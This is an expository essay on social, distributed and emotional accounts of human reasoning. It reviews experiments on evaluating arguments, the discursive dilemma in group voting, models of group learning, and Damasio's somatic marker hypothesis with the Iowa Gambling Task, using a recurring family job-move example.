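*The Selective Laziness of Reasoning* (Trouche, Johansson and colleagues, 2016) tested whether people treat the same argument differently as speakers and as listeners. To do this, the researchers needed people to judge their own arguments without recognising them. In the first experiment, 237 people in the United States solved five short logic problems online, choosing one of five answers to each and explaining their choice. They then saw each problem again, with a reminder of their own answer and a different answer and explanation, and could change their minds. The researchers told them that the different answers and explanations came from other participants, but had written the explanations themselves.

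For one problem, the researchers presented the person's own answer and argument from a few minutes earlier as the other participant's, and told the person they had given a different answer. When the researchers revealed this at the end, 53% said they had noticed, and the researchers left them out of the main analysis. Of the remaining 108 people, 56% had rejected their own argument. They rejected 66% of the arguments for wrong answers and 41% of those for right answers.

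The second experiment, with 174 people, added a stage at the start in which participants gave a quick, intuitive answer. They then wrote an argument for that answer and could change the answer if they wished. Writing the argument did not help them catch mistakes. Among the 86 people in the main analysis, 20% of those with a wrong quick answer changed it, as did 24% of those with a right one. When they later saw their own arguments presented as someone else's, they rejected 69% of the arguments for wrong answers and 43% of those for right answers.

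In both experiments the share of correct answers to the switched problem rose by about 20 percentage points, to 62% and 64%. This rise is less impressive than it looks, because the second time participants saw two answers, exactly one of which was correct, and a coin toss between them would have given 50%. Better evidence is that participants rejected 66% of the bad arguments and 41% of the good ones. Neither a coin toss nor loyalty to the answer labelled as their own would have produced that difference. They may still have been comparing the two answers rather than weighing the argument.

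People who noticed the switch were excluded, and those who had solved the problem correctly were more likely to notice it, so the results come mainly from weaker solvers. Discover magazine suggested that some of them weren't paying much attention. Inattention could explain why they didn't recognise their own words, but it less easily explains why they were more critical of the bad arguments. The experiment supports the difference between speakers and listeners for puzzles in which nobody has a stake, but a parent who badly wants to move may be a less fair listener.

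### The prover and the sceptic

A strict listener is even more important in Dutilh Novaes's account of deduction, the kind of argument whose conclusion must be true if its premises are. In *The Dialogical Roots of Deduction*, she describes a proof as a conversation between two characters, Prover and Sceptic. Prover asks Sceptic to grant some premises, then tries to lead Sceptic step by step to a conclusion. Sceptic can ask why a step follows or give a counterexample, a case where everything granted so far is true but the next step is false.

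Suppose Prover claims that the sum of any two odd numbers is even. Sceptic asks why. Prover says that 3 + 5 is 8 and 7 + 9 is 16, but Sceptic replies that two examples don't prove it for all odd numbers. So Prover asks Sceptic to grant that every odd number is one more than twice some whole number, and Sceptic agrees. Prover then writes the two numbers as 2*a* + 1 and 2*b* + 1, which add up to 2*a* + 2*b* + 2. Sceptic accepts this but asks why the sum has to be even. Prover answers that it is twice (*a* + *b* + 1). Sceptic has no objection left, because the steps hold for any whole numbers *a* and *b*.

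Prover and Sceptic compete at every step, since Prover wants to reach the conclusion and Sceptic tries to prevent it. But they also cooperate, because a Sceptic who let bad steps pass or stubbornly refused good ones would spoil the proof for both. Dutilh Novaes uses this to explain some odd features of deduction. A proof has to hold in every case because Sceptic may bring up any case. It goes in small, clear steps because Sceptic may question any step. People who do logic have to set aside their own beliefs about the premises because Sceptic has granted the premises for the sake of argument.

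Either her account or Mercier and Sperber's could be true without the other, since she describes a specialised practice that people developed over centuries and still have to learn, and they describe a biological trait. Mercier and Sperber think people use logic in ordinary arguments mainly to clarify the structure of a case that is only probable. Prover can't be lazy in the way Martin is, because a passable argument isn't a proof. Families rarely need proofs when they discuss a decision, but the woman's partner can still act as Sceptic. The partner might grant that the new salary is higher and ask whether it follows that they would be better off, since it wouldn't if the rent were twice as high.

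### Choosing what is easiest to defend

Often nobody acts as the sceptic, and a person has to decide using only their own reasons. In *Reason-based choice*, Shafir, Simonson and Tversky (1993) proposed that people facing a hard choice often look for or construct reasons to resolve the conflict and to justify the choice to themselves and others. Mercier and Sperber go further, predicting that when people have only weak intuitions about what to do, reasoning will lead them to the option that is easiest to defend, even if it isn't the best.

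One of Mercier and Sperber's main examples is a 1989 study by the marketing researcher Itamar Simonson, in which people chose between beers. Beer A was cheaper and beer B was better, and both were popular when they were the only options. Some people also had a third option, beer C, which cost more than B and was no better. Hardly anyone has a reason to buy C, but its presence made more people choose B. Mercier and Sperber explain that people can easily argue for B when C is present, because B is just as good and costs less. The effect was stronger when people had to justify their choice. Choices based on such reasons also matched people's previously stated preferences less well.

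Something similar could happen with the job offer. Suppose the woman is torn between staying and going, and then a second firm in the new city offers her the same work for less money. The second offer tells her very little about whether to leave home, but she can now easily justify the first to her partner, her friends and herself by saying that it's much better than the second.

People can also turn down an option when their reason for choosing it depends on something they don't yet know. Amos Tversky and Eldar Shafir asked people to imagine that they had just taken a gamble with an even chance of winning $200 or losing $100, and could take it again. Most would play again if they had won, since they could afford to lose some of their winnings. Most would also play again if they had lost, since they might win the money back. But most of those who didn't yet know the result would refuse, because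 they couldn't rely on either reason.

The woman might be waiting to hear about a promotion at her current firm. If she gets it, she would still accept the new job, because she could return later at the higher level. If she doesn't, she would accept because she has no future where she is. She may put off accepting until she hears, even though she would take the offer either way. It would help her to consider each outcome separately and ask what she would do.

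An individualist can accept much of this, since people may want reasons just to settle their own minds. The effect of having to justify a choice is better evidence for a social account. As further tests, Mercier and Sperber predict that a demanding second task will reduce these mistakes and that animals won't make them at all. In experiments on the same effect, an easy argument swayed people less when they knew the products or had fuller descriptions of them. The woman is probably more easily swayed if she has never seen the new city than if she has spent a month there.

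### What a speaker gains

The theory as described so far assumes that a speaker benefits from convincing people, and Dogramaci asks how. The speaker would certainly benefit from making others believe whatever suits her. But myside bias helps her find arguments for what she already believes, true or false, and it isn't obvious why spreading those beliefs would benefit her.

He goes through the possible cases for two people who disagree about tomorrow's weather. If they have the same evidence, the one who argues harder is as likely as the other to have misread it. If one of them knows that she has better evidence, she can share it, and no bias is needed. If she has better evidence without knowing it, pushing her own view would help, but under the same policy she would push it just as hard when her evidence was worse.

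One reply, based on the example of the engineers, is that the benefit comes from dividing the search for reasons. Dogramaci thinks bridges are a special case, because the reasons for and against most everyday choices aren't hard to find, and when people do miss them, myside bias is usually to blame. Human minds may search better when they argue for only one side, but that would need explaining too. After reading a draft, Mercier suggested that both people do best to assume at first that they are right and let listeners sort the true beliefs from the false. Dogramaci was not convinced that this is more efficient than giving way sooner.

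Mercier's reply is better than Dogramaci allows, but it doesn't go far enough. Always arguing for one's own view is a neutral policy only if listeners accept good and bad arguments equally often. In the first experiment by Trouche and colleagues, listeners accepted 59% of arguments for right answers and 34% of arguments for wrong ones. If speakers were right half the time and always argued for their own view, about 63% of the views these listeners adopted would be correct. People are also often well placed to find arguments for their own view, and a challenge may make them put into words something they had only half noticed. Dogramaci grants that this might be a small benefit.

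But this shows only that arguing is useful, not that arguing for one side is, because the same listeners could filter an even-handed speaker's arguments just as well. The remaining argument for the bias is that it saves effort, and how much it saves depends on how hard the reasons are to find. They can be hard to find in a decision about a family's future, where the woman had not thought of the exams. But people are also biased in a puzzle with four cards, where reasons are easier to find.

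A different reply works for practical decisions. The woman believes "We should move" and also wants her partner to believe it, so being good at defending it benefits her directly. However, this makes reasoning look like a tool for getting one's way. Santibáñez Yáñez (2012), in *Mercier and Sperber's Argumentative Theory of Reasoning*, reports that Mercier and Sperber want to correct this "mere rhetoric" reading more than any other. The reply also doesn't explain the bias in abstract puzzles, unless people carry over a habit they formed in arguments about what to do.

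Dogramaci also asks why evolution would have left people so bad at reasoning alone, when early humans must often have faced problems by themselves. Mercier and Sperber can answer that other kinds of inference dealt with most of those problems, but it would still have been useful to check those inferences without bias. Dogramaci's objections weaken the step from the observed difference between speakers and listeners to a claim about why reasoning evolved, though they don't cast doubt on the difference itself.

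### Reasons and reputation

In *The Enigma of Reason*, Mercier and Sperber argue that reasoning has a second function, justifying oneself. By giving reasons, people show which norms they accept and what others can expect of them, which protects their reputations and helps them coordinate. Dogramaci finds this claim unclear because Mercier and Sperber also say that the reasons people give are often not what moved them, and he asks how a made-up reason could help anyone decide whether to trust the person who gives it. He adds that explaining reasoning by its effect on reputation is incomplete until someone says what evolutionary benefit reputation brings, just as saying that people sleep in order to rest explains little.

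The missing benefit may be help from others. People choose whom to work and live with, so someone with a good reputation is likely to get more help. The best answer to the worry about invented reasons is that a public reason commits the speaker, much as a promise does, even if it wasn't her motive. Suppose she turns down the job and gives the exams as her reason. Her partner can then expect her to consider moving in two years, and may trust her less if she comes up with a new excuse. But this requires people to remember each other's reasons and hold each other to them, and the argument needs evidence that early humans did so often enough to matter.

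*Obstacles to the spread of unintuitive beliefs* describes an experiment that suggests reputation and persuasion can conflict. Experimenters told participants the surprising but correct answer to a reasoning problem, and the participants accepted it on their authority. When the participants then had to convince someone else, they made up bad arguments. None of them mentioned that the experimenters had told them the answer, which was probably the best argument they had. They may have wanted to look as if they had worked it out themselves. That would support the idea that reasons serve reputation, but it also makes the theory harder to test, because a result that fits one of the two functions badly can always be attributed to the other.

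### Leaving the thinking to someone else

Even fair listeners who all want the truth may not find it together. *Cooperative Dilemmas in Rational Debate* (Handfield, Garcia and colleagues, 2025) presents a mathematical model of two debaters who want true beliefs but dislike changing their minds.

Suppose the woman and her partner are debating three questions: whether the new firm is growing, whether the job is secure, and whether the partner would find work. There are 2³ = 8 possible sets of yes-or-no answers, and one of them is the truth. Each debater starts with a set at random. The argument "the firm is growing, therefore the job is secure" rules out the two sets in which the firm is growing but the job isn't secure. Anyone who held one of those sets has to move to another that is still open, changing as few answers as possible. The debaters' payoff is

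*u* = *w* × *v* − *d*

where *v* is the number of true beliefs a debater has at the end, *d* is the number of times they changed their mind about any of the questions, and *w* is how many changes of mind a true belief is worth to them. If *w* is 3, a debater who ends with two true beliefs after one change scores 6 − 1 = 5. Getting all three right after five changes scores only 9 − 5 = 4, so that debater would rather stay wrong about something.

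Of the several strategies debaters can follow, the "bold" ones are best at finding the truth. A bold debater argues either from her own beliefs to a conclusion she rejects, or from the other person's beliefs to a conclusion that person rejects. Every such argument forces someone to change their mind, unless they already have the whole truth. A "compromising" debater might argue from her own beliefs to something the other person accepts, which forces a change only if the two disagree about it. Either debater can also refuse to talk.

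Handfield and colleagues then looked for stable outcomes, in which neither debater could do better by switching strategy alone. When the debaters care little about truth, both refuse to talk, and on average each is right about half the questions. When they care a great deal about it and the debate is short, both are bold. In a wide range between these cases, one is bold and the other compromises. The bold debater clears away false positions, and the other benefits while changing their mind less often. Like two drivers stuck behind a snowdrift, each would rather the other did the work, but would do it alone rather than leave it undone. The pair end up somewhat less accurate than if both had been bold.

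In a narrow range of cases, debaters who care more about truth end up with fewer true beliefs. No fixed pair of strategies is stable in these cases, so each debater has to choose at random, with odds that leave the other nothing to gain by preferring one strategy to another. The more one debater wants the truth, the more often the other has to frustrate that wish to keep the first debater's options equally attractive. This result depends on people behaving like ideal game players, so it is less likely to occur in a real family than the simpler temptation to let someone else do the thinking. When debaters sometimes accept invalid arguments, refusing to talk becomes the stable outcome much more often.

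In the basic version of the model, the debaters accept every valid argument and no invalid ones, so they are better listeners than Mercier and Sperber's theory requires. Their debates can still fall short because changing one's mind is unpleasant. But the model's debaters gain nothing by convincing each other, whereas the theory treats that gain as central. A bold debater who starts from the other person's beliefs and argues for something that person rejects is doing what Mercier and Sperber say a persuader does. Someone who likes to win arguments might do this gladly, and both people could benefit. A partner desperate to stay may look up the exam results of pupils who changed schools, which the woman would probably not have done on her own.

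## Reasoning carried out by a group

Even on Mercier and Sperber's account, the woman and her partner each reason with their own mind when they argue about the job. Defenders of the distributed account claim that sometimes the group itself does the reasoning, whether it is a couple, a crew or a committee. Some base this claim on observations of people working together, and others on the logic of voting.

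### Finding a ship's position

In *Cognition in the Wild*, the cognitive anthropologist Hutchins (1995) treats the navigation team of a US Navy ship as a single "cognitive and computational system". He had gone to sea to study how individuals think in their normal surroundings, and realised how much of the thinking was spread across the team only after his first period aboard.

One person usually navigates a ship alone. But Seifert and Hutchins explain in *Learning from Error* that near a port, where a ship has little room to manoeuvre, the work can be too much for one person and a team takes over. Keller and Bazerman (1996), in *Review Symposium*, describe a team of up to ten people that fixes the ship's position about every three minutes. Two bearing takers stand outside, one on each side of the ship. At a signal over the intercom, together they sight three landmarks and read off each one's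 bearing, its direction in degrees clockwise from north. They report the bearings to a recorder on the bridge, who writes them in a log and repeats them aloud. The plotter sets each bearing on a protractor with a long arm, lays the arm across the landmark on the chart, and draws a line along which the ship must lie.

Suppose a lighthouse bears 000° and a tower 090°. The ship is then due south of the lighthouse and due west of the tower, and only one point on the chart fits both. As a check, the third line should pass close to that point, forming a tiny triangle with the other two if all the readings are good. If a bearing taker misreads the third bearing by three degrees and the landmark is two nautical miles away, the line misses the point by about 200 yards and the triangle is much bigger.

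Nobody on the team performs the whole computation that turns the view from the deck into a position on the chart. It passes through at least four people, a log and the chart. The bearing takers see the landmarks, but to them a bearing may be just three digits on a scale. The plotter works out what the digits mean, but relies on other people to read and report them.

Seifert and Hutchins found that navy navigation teams made a surprising number of errors but caught and corrected virtually all of them. Catching them depended on how the navy organised the work. Sailors start with simple jobs like taking bearings and later move on to processing the numbers, so the person who receives a bad number has usually done the job that produced it. People also overhear each other, and on some ships one experienced navigator does none of the work and only watches for mistakes. Testing each sailor separately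 might show how often they made errors, but not how many of those errors the team would catch.

A routine fix is inference, since it produces a belief about the ship's position from other information, but it involves little reasoning in the sense of considering reasons. The crew has to reason when a large triangle suggests that something is wrong. Hutchins (2007), in *Enaction, imagination, and insight*, describes a ship whose main gyrocompass failed as it entered a narrow channel. The crew then had to calculate each bearing from the magnetic compass:

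true bearing = compass heading + deviation + variation + relative bearing

Deviation is the compass error due to magnetism on the ship, and variation is the difference between magnetic north and true north. The relative bearing is the landmark's direction measured from the ship's heading. The crew plotted 38 lines without including deviation, and got some very large triangles. The plotter moved the protractor on the chart and found that turning two lines slightly clockwise would make the triangle smaller. While setting up the third line, the plotter suddenly stopped, checked the deviation table, and came back saying that they should add three degrees to everything, which worked.

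The case gives the distributed account only partial support. Other people supplied the numbers, and the chart made the pattern visible, but one person had the insight. Hutchins says that his earlier analysis, which treated the incident as a computation, couldn't explain the discovery. His newer explanation, which he admits is speculative, centres on how the plotter's hands and eyes worked with the tools. He doesn't claim that the group is always the right thing to study, because where to draw the boundary depends on what one wants to explain, and for some purposes it should be drawn at a person's skin.

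### Causes of thinking or parts of it

A cup of coffee may help the woman think about the job offer, but it isn't part of her thinking. An individualist can say the same about the log, the chart and the recorder. They affect what the plotter thinks, but it doesn't follow that they are parts of a larger thinker. Philosophers call it the *coupling-constitution fallacy* to infer that something is part of a process because it is closely connected to it.

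Hutchins replies that researchers who study only what happens inside each person will leave some things unexplained, such as why so few errors get past the team. But individualists can also cite the intercom and the career ladder as causes. A better reply is that the log, unlike coffee, holds the numbers that the computation uses, as memory does for someone doing sums in their head. If someone changed a digit in the log before the plotter used it, the ship's position on the chart would move by a calculable amount.

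Theiner, Allen and Goldstone (2010), in *Recognizing group cognition*, argue that some of the abilities people normally credit to individuals, such as memory and problem solving, also belong to groups. They consider particular abilities rather than looking for a general mark that separates thinking from everything else. On this approach, there is good reason to credit a crew with the ability to correct its own mistakes if it notices and corrects them much as a careful person does.

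Sceptics think more is needed. Rupert, in *Against Group Cognitive States*, asks whether common statements such as "Microsoft intends to develop a new operating system" are literally true. Rupert (2019), in *Group Minds and Natural Kinds*, treats this as a question for the philosophy of science, about what makes a state cognitive and what evidence would show that a group has one. *Is Distributed Cognition Group Level Cognition?* replies to Theiner and colleagues that when people say a group solved a problem, they need only mean that several people brought about the solution. The group doesn't have to be an additional agent, even if no member could have solved the problem alone.

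This seems right about the ship, since nothing in the account of the fix requires the crew, as a crew, to believe or want anything. But a process can be spread across several people without belonging to an additional thinker, so the objection to a group thinker does not refute the claim about the process. The sociologist Bruno Latour, who reviewed the book alongside Keller and Bazerman, went much further and held that it makes no sense for any sailor to say "I compute". That is hard to accept, given that one sailor usually navigates alone.

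### A family that contradicts itself

There is a better argument for a group thinker in List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, which is about groups that vote on connected questions. Suppose the family agrees to move if the new job is better than the old one and they can afford the move, and otherwise to stay. They vote as follows:

| | Is the job better? | Can we afford the move? | Should we move? |
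|---|---|---|---|
| Woman | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Partner | Yes | No | No |
| Teenager | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each of them is consistent. But as a family they had agreed to move if the job was better and they could afford the move, and they have decided that both conditions hold and that they shouldn't move. This is possible because a different majority accepts each condition, and only the woman belongs to both. List and Pettit call this the *discursive dilemma*.

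Legal scholars had already noticed the problem in courts. Two of three judges may find that there was a valid contract, and two may find that the defendant's behaviour would have broken it, while only one finds the defendant liable. List and Pettit add a more extreme case. Three workers are deciding whether to give up a pay rise to pay for a safety device. They think they should do so only if the danger is serious, the device is effective and the loss of pay is bearable. Each worker rejects a different one of these conditions, so all three oppose giving up the pay rise, even though each condition passes by two votes to one.

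The family moves if it votes on the two conditions and accepts whatever follows (*premise-based voting*), but stays if it votes only on whether to move (*conclusion-based voting*).

Premise-based voting gives the family a consistent set of reasons, but it makes them move when two of the three think they shouldn't. It also gives people a reason to vote tactically. The teenager, if they want to stay, can pretend to think the move is too expensive, and the family will stay. Conclusion-based voting follows what most of them think they should do, but leaves them without an agreed reason for it. If the firm asks the woman why her family decided against moving, she can't say that they thought it too expensive or that they didn't think the job was better, because most of them disagree with each statement.

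People may also disagree about which questions are the premises. A teenager who is certain the family shouldn't move could treat that as a reason to doubt they can afford to. The Condorcet jury theorem addresses the separate question of which procedure gets the right answer more often.

### Why another voting rule doesn't help

The family might hope that a cleverer rule than majority voting would solve the problem. List and Pettit prove that no rule can meet all of these conditions:

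- *Universal domain*: the rule works for any combination of opinions, as long as each person's own opinions are complete and consistent and include whatever follows from them.
- *Anonymity*: everyone counts equally, so the result doesn't depend on who holds which opinions.
- *Systematicity*: the rule treats all questions alike, and the result on each question depends only on people's answers to that question.
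- *Collective rationality*: the group takes a position on every question, never accepts both a claim and its denial, and accepts whatever follows from what it has accepted.

The theorem applies to any group of two or more people who judge at least two separate claims, the claim that both are true, and the claim that they are not both true.

The family's votes are enough to prove it for three people. Anonymity and systematicity together mean that claims with the same number of supporters must get the same result. Three claims have two supporters each: "the job is better", "we can afford it" and "these aren't both true". The family must therefore accept all three or reject all three. If it accepts them all, it contradicts itself. If it rejects them all, it has rejected "these aren't both true", so it must accept that both are true, and therefore that the job is better, which it has rejected.

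The proof extends to larger odd-numbered groups by adding people in pairs, with one person who accepts both claims and one who rejects both. Each pair adds one supporter to each of the three statements, so the argument works as before. In an even-numbered group, "both are true" and "these aren't both true" can have the same number of supporters, so the rule would have to accept both or neither.

A group can escape by giving up one of the conditions:

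- They can talk until their opinions line up, giving up universal domain. They don't have to agree. Suppose the teenager still thinks the job is no better but comes to think that the family can't afford the move. The majority now thinks that the job is better but the move is too expensive, so they should stay. This is consistent, and it is exactly what the partner thinks, because the partner is now in the middle.
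- They can give one person the final say, which breaks anonymity.
- They can let some questions settle others, as premise-based voting does, which breaks systematicity.
- They can accept only claims with unusually strong support, and so leave some questions open. With three questions, List and Pettit's safe threshold is more than two thirds of the votes, which in a family of three means everyone. The family would then have no collective opinion on any of the questions, and would probably stay by default when the offer expired.

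List and Pettit acknowledge that systematicity is the most controversial of their three conditions on the rule. A family can reasonably treat "Should we move?" differently from "Can we afford it?", since its answer to the first is supposed to depend on its answer to the second. Groups can still be consistent under the theorem, but they can't guarantee it by polling their members in the same way on every question.

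### A view of its own

Some groups can't avoid the problem by voting only on what to do, because people expect them to give reasons or to stand by what they have said. List and Pettit describe a political party that votes in January to cut taxes and in June to spend more on defence. In September it has to decide whether to cut other spending. If most members vote no, the party may have three policies that each have majority support but can't all be carried out together.

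The members can treat the earlier votes as commitments and overrule the September majority, or they can reverse one of those votes. Either way, the party will have a position that most members reject. List and Pettit infer that unless members' opinions happen to line up, a group can be consistent only by sometimes departing from the majority view on a question, and in this sense it needs a view of its own. Their 2002 paper doesn't argue that such a group is an agent, but it gives people who think so a good starting point.

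An individualist can answer that the group's view is still only the members' judgements plus a rule. Anyone who knew how each family member voted on the two premises, and that the family used premise-based voting, could work out the family's view without knowing anything about a family mind.

This is true, but members' opinions about moving don't determine the family's view about moving. The three workers all oppose giving up their pay rise, yet their collective view is that they should give it up if they use premise-based voting, and that they shouldn't if they use conclusion-based voting. To predict what they will do as a group, one needs to know their procedure and how they judged the premises. The individualist's argument may also prove too much. A person's beliefs presumably depend entirely on the activity of their brain cells and the connections between them, but few people conclude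 that nobody has beliefs.

However, a group that reaches a view by premise-based voting hasn't necessarily reasoned its way there, since a spreadsheet could apply the same procedure. The family comes closer to reasoning as a group when one partner looks at the votes and says, "We've agreed that it's a better job and that we can afford it, so either we go or we take one of those back." The other partner, who thinks they can't afford it, now has to argue from what the family has accepted or persuade the others to reconsider it. People on committees often do this. Individuals still do the thinking and remain responsible for how they vote, but they are thinking about what "we" should conclude from what "we" have accepted. Whether to call this group reasoning is partly a matter of definition. But it doesn't fit well with an account on which other people only supply information, because the second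 partner is reasoning from a premise they don't believe.

### Good methods for one person and for many

Even if only individuals reason, a way of reasoning that works well for one person may work badly for a group. *The Independence Thesis* (Mayo-Wilson, Zollman and Danks, 2011) is named for the claim that rational people can form an irrational group and irrational people can form a rational one. The paper tests this claim with a mathematical model of people who learn by trying things and sharing their results.

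The learners could be doctors testing treatments. In each round, every doctor chooses a treatment, which works with a fixed but unknown probability. Doctors see their own results and those of their neighbours in a network. A method of choosing treatments succeeds if the chance that a doctor chooses a best treatment approaches 1 over the rounds. Mayo-Wilson and colleagues judge methods by actions rather than beliefs because a doctor who kept cycling through all the treatments would learn which was best but would still give patients the others.

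Suppose treatment A works for 60% of patients and treatment B for 50%. A doctor working alone uses whichever has done better so far, but in round *n* she tries the other one with probability 1/*n*. The sum 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + ... grows without limit, so she is certain to keep trying both treatments and will recover from early bad luck. Because 1/*n* keeps shrinking, she eventually uses A almost every time.

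Now suppose that she shares results with a colleague. Since they have more evidence, they both experiment less, trying the other treatment with probability 1/*n*². In the first round, A fails for one of them and B works for the other. The chance that a particular doctor never tries A again, as long as the other doesn't either, is

(1 − 1/4) × (1 − 1/9) × (1 − 1/16) × ... = 1/2

so there is a 1/4 chance that neither of them ever does. If B has worked at least once in the first ten rounds and A never has, this chance rises to 83%. Each doctor's method would have found the better treatment if she had worked alone, but together they may use the worse one forever. Hutchins found something similar in computer simulations of communities of simple neural networks, where more communication was not always better.

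A bias that misleads a doctor working alone can also help a group. Suppose each doctor has a favourite treatment. She uses it if nothing else has done better, and otherwise still tries it with probability 1/*n*. The rest of the time she uses whatever has done best. A doctor who favours B and works alone will start with B and never try anything else, because an untried treatment has no successes. But if she shares results with a doctor who favours A, the better treatment, both treatments keep getting a fair trial and both doctors end up using A. They are a little like Mercier and Sperber's two engineers, who each argue for their own bridge, but the doctors learn from results rather than arguments. The bias helps only because each option has someone who favours it and everyone is willing to switch.

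Mayo-Wilson and colleagues claim only "qualified support" for the independence thesis. They prove that a group will succeed if everyone in it uses one of the methods that succeed for a person whatever their neighbours do. Their results are also about the very long run. Doctors may treat thousands of patients, but a family will decide whether to move to another city only a few times. The model doesn't require a group mind either, since individual doctors make all the choices. An individualist can therefore accept that groups need standards of their own while denying that groups think.

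Rich and Liu (2024), in *The Independence Thesis in Practice*, accept that individual and group rationality can diverge in theory, but are sceptical of explanations that attribute a real group's success to its members' irrationality. They discuss information cascades, in which people follow earlier people's choices instead of their own evidence. Someone who acts on her own evidence may do worse for herself, but she gives later people new information. Rich and Liu propose understanding cascades in terms of cooperative inquiry, and on that view she may be contributing to the group rather than reasoning badly.

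## Emotion as a guide in practical reasoning

A person or family can weigh reasons for and against a move only if they care how it turns out. The new salary counts in favour of the job because the woman wants what it would buy, and the exams count against it because she cares what happens to her child. People make four claims about emotion's role: that it supplies the ends people reason towards, limits what they notice and consider, marks options as good or bad from past experience, and is one input to a balance of goals and beliefs. Evidence for one claim often doesn't support another.

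### Ends and attention

The philosopher David Hume wrote in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40) that "reason is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions". By reason he meant working out what is true, including what causes what. The woman can learn by reasoning that the new job would raise her income, but this will move her only if she wants more money. Hume counted desires among the passions, and thought that people often mistake the calm ones for reason. So if she decides coolly, for the sake of a pension in thirty years, a passion still moves her. He also thought reason could correct passions indirectly. If she fears the crime in the new city and then learns that the city is safer than her own, the fear should go.

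This claim is about where motives come from, and it doesn't imply that people should follow their strongest feelings. It fits easily with expected utility theory, which takes what a person wants as given. Followers of Immanuel Kant reply that reason can set some ends by itself, such as keeping a promise one no longer wants to keep. Experiments on emotion are unlikely to settle this disagreement, because a person might feel a pull towards keeping a promise before they see that they ought to keep it, or as a result of seeing it.

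In *The Rationality of Emotion* (1987), Ronald de Sousa proposed a different role for emotion: making some facts stand out before any reasoning starts. The woman knows a vast number of facts, most of them irrelevant to the move, and she would never finish if she had to check each one for relevance. If she is worried about her child, she thinks of schools and exams without first having to dismiss the colour of the kitchen. The philosopher Patricia Greenspan likewise holds that emotions direct attention and reduce the options to a manageable number. In *Emotions and Reasons* (1988), she added that uncomfortable feelings such as anxiety give people an extra reason to act, since acting may bring relief.

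A filter like this can also hide good options. A woman who is anxious to escape her boss may consider only whether to go or stay, and never think of asking the new firm to wait until the exams are over. She can't easily tell what she has missed, but her partner, who has different worries, may notice it at once.

### A man who could not decide

The best-known evidence that people need emotion to decide well comes from a patient of the neurologist Antonio Damasio. In *Descartes' Error*, Damasio describes a man he calls Elliot, who had surgery to remove a benign brain tumour and damaged tissue from his frontal lobes. Elliot could still talk, calculate and remember. But when he had to sort a client's documents at work, he might spend a whole afternoon considering whether to order them by date, size or relevance to the case. His employer dismissed him, and so did later ones. He went into business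 with a disreputable partner against his friends' advice and lost all his savings. He divorced, married a woman his family and friends disapproved of, and divorced again.

Damasio expected tests for frontal lobe damage to reveal the problem, but Elliot did well on all of them. His intelligence was in the superior range. He could make sensible guesses about things he didn't know, such as the number of giraffes in New York, and he scored normally on a personality test. Damasio then noticed that Elliot described the ruin of his life without showing distress. After looking at pictures of burning houses and injured people, Elliot told the researchers that subjects which had once moved him strongly no longer did, a condition Damasio summed up as "to know but not to feel".

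Elliot's case doesn't show which of emotion's supposed functions had failed. The afternoon he spent on the documents looks like a failure to filter. Another of Damasio's patients, described in Discover's *thinking faster*, spent most of half an hour listing reasons for and against two possible dates for an appointment, which looks like the same failure. A follower of Hume might say that Elliot no longer cared enough about his ends, while Damasio might say that his past failures no longer put him off. Or the surgery may have damaged two separate abilities that depend on neighbouring parts of the brain, in which case his lack of feeling didn't cause his bad decisions.

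Damasio's own explanation is the *somatic marker hypothesis* ("somatic" means "of the body"). In *The somatic marker hypothesis and the possible functions of the prefrontal cortex*, Damasio (1996) proposes that when something turns out well or badly, a person has an emotional response, which includes changes in the body. In his account, the *ventromedial prefrontal cortex*, a region low in the middle of the frontal lobes, stores a link between that kind of situation and that response. When a similar situation comes up, the link brings back part of the response. This marks an option as good or bad, so the person can drop some options at once and reason about the rest.

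Suppose the woman once moved for a job and was lonely for a year. When she imagines the new city, her stomach sinks, and she pays more attention to what could go wrong. The marker can be unconscious. It can also occur without a change in the body, since Damasio thinks the brain can imitate the bodily state through an "as if" loop. Without markers, he argues, the options look much the same, and the person has to compare them by logic alone, which is slow and may ignore past experience.

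### The Iowa Gambling Task

*Insensitivity to future consequences following damage to human prefrontal cortex* (Bechara, Damasio and colleagues, 1994) introduced a card game, now called the Iowa Gambling Task, to measure the patients' problem in a laboratory. The player gets a loan of $2,000 in play money and takes cards one at a time from any of four decks, trying to make as much money as possible. Every card wins some money, but some also carry a penalty. The game ends after 100 cards, though the player doesn't know this.

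| Deck | Gain per card | Penalties in ten cards | Net over ten cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | Five, totalling $1,250 | −$250 |
| B | $100 | One of $1,250 | −$250 |
| C | $50 | Five, totalling $250 | +$250 |
| D | $50 | One of $250 | +$250 |

The 44 healthy players tried all the decks, at first favoured A and B, which pay more per card, and then moved to C and D. Nine people with damage to other parts of the brain played much the same way. A small group of patients with ventromedial damage started the same way but kept returning to A and B. One of them played again after a month, the next day and six months later, and didn't improve. In a version where the penalty came with every card and the rewards came later, the patients again chose according to the immediate result. Bechara and colleagues concluded that the patients were insensitive to the future, whether it held gains or losses.

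In *Deciding advantageously before knowing the advantageous strategy*, Bechara, Damasio and colleagues (1997) then used skin conductance to measure how much players sweated before each choice, and periodically stopped the game to ask what they knew. Healthy players began to choose well, and to sweat more before risky choices, while they still could not say which decks were risky. The patients never developed this sweating response, and some kept choosing the bad decks even after working out which ones they were. The researchers concluded that unconscious biases guide people before conscious knowledge does, and that without these biases, knowledge may not be enough to make people choose well.

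### What the players knew

Maia and McClelland (2004), in *A reexamination of the evidence for the somatic marker hypothesis*, suspected that the players in the 1997 experiment knew more than the researchers had found out. The researchers had asked only broad questions, such as "Tell me all you know about what is going on in this game," and people may leave out things they aren't sure of when answering these. Maia and McClelland asked 20 students the original questions, and asked another 20 to rate each deck, estimate what they would win or lose with it, and say which deck they would choose if they had to stick to one.

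Maia and McClelland also changed the test of a good choice. Deck B pays $100 nine times in a row before its first penalty, so a player who likes it early on is responding sensibly to the results so far. They therefore counted a deck as good if it was one of the two that had done best for that player by then.

At every stage, most of the students who got the detailed questions could identify a good deck, and they did so more reliably than they chose one. When they chose well, they could nearly always report facts about the decks that would justify the choice. This removes the need to suppose that an unconscious signal guided them, though, as Maia and McClelland point out, it doesn't prove that conscious knowledge did. The sweating could also be a result of what players already knew, or a response to uncertainty, because the bad decks in the original game also varied more. When other researchers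 changed the game so that the good decks varied more, players sweated more before choosing the good ones.

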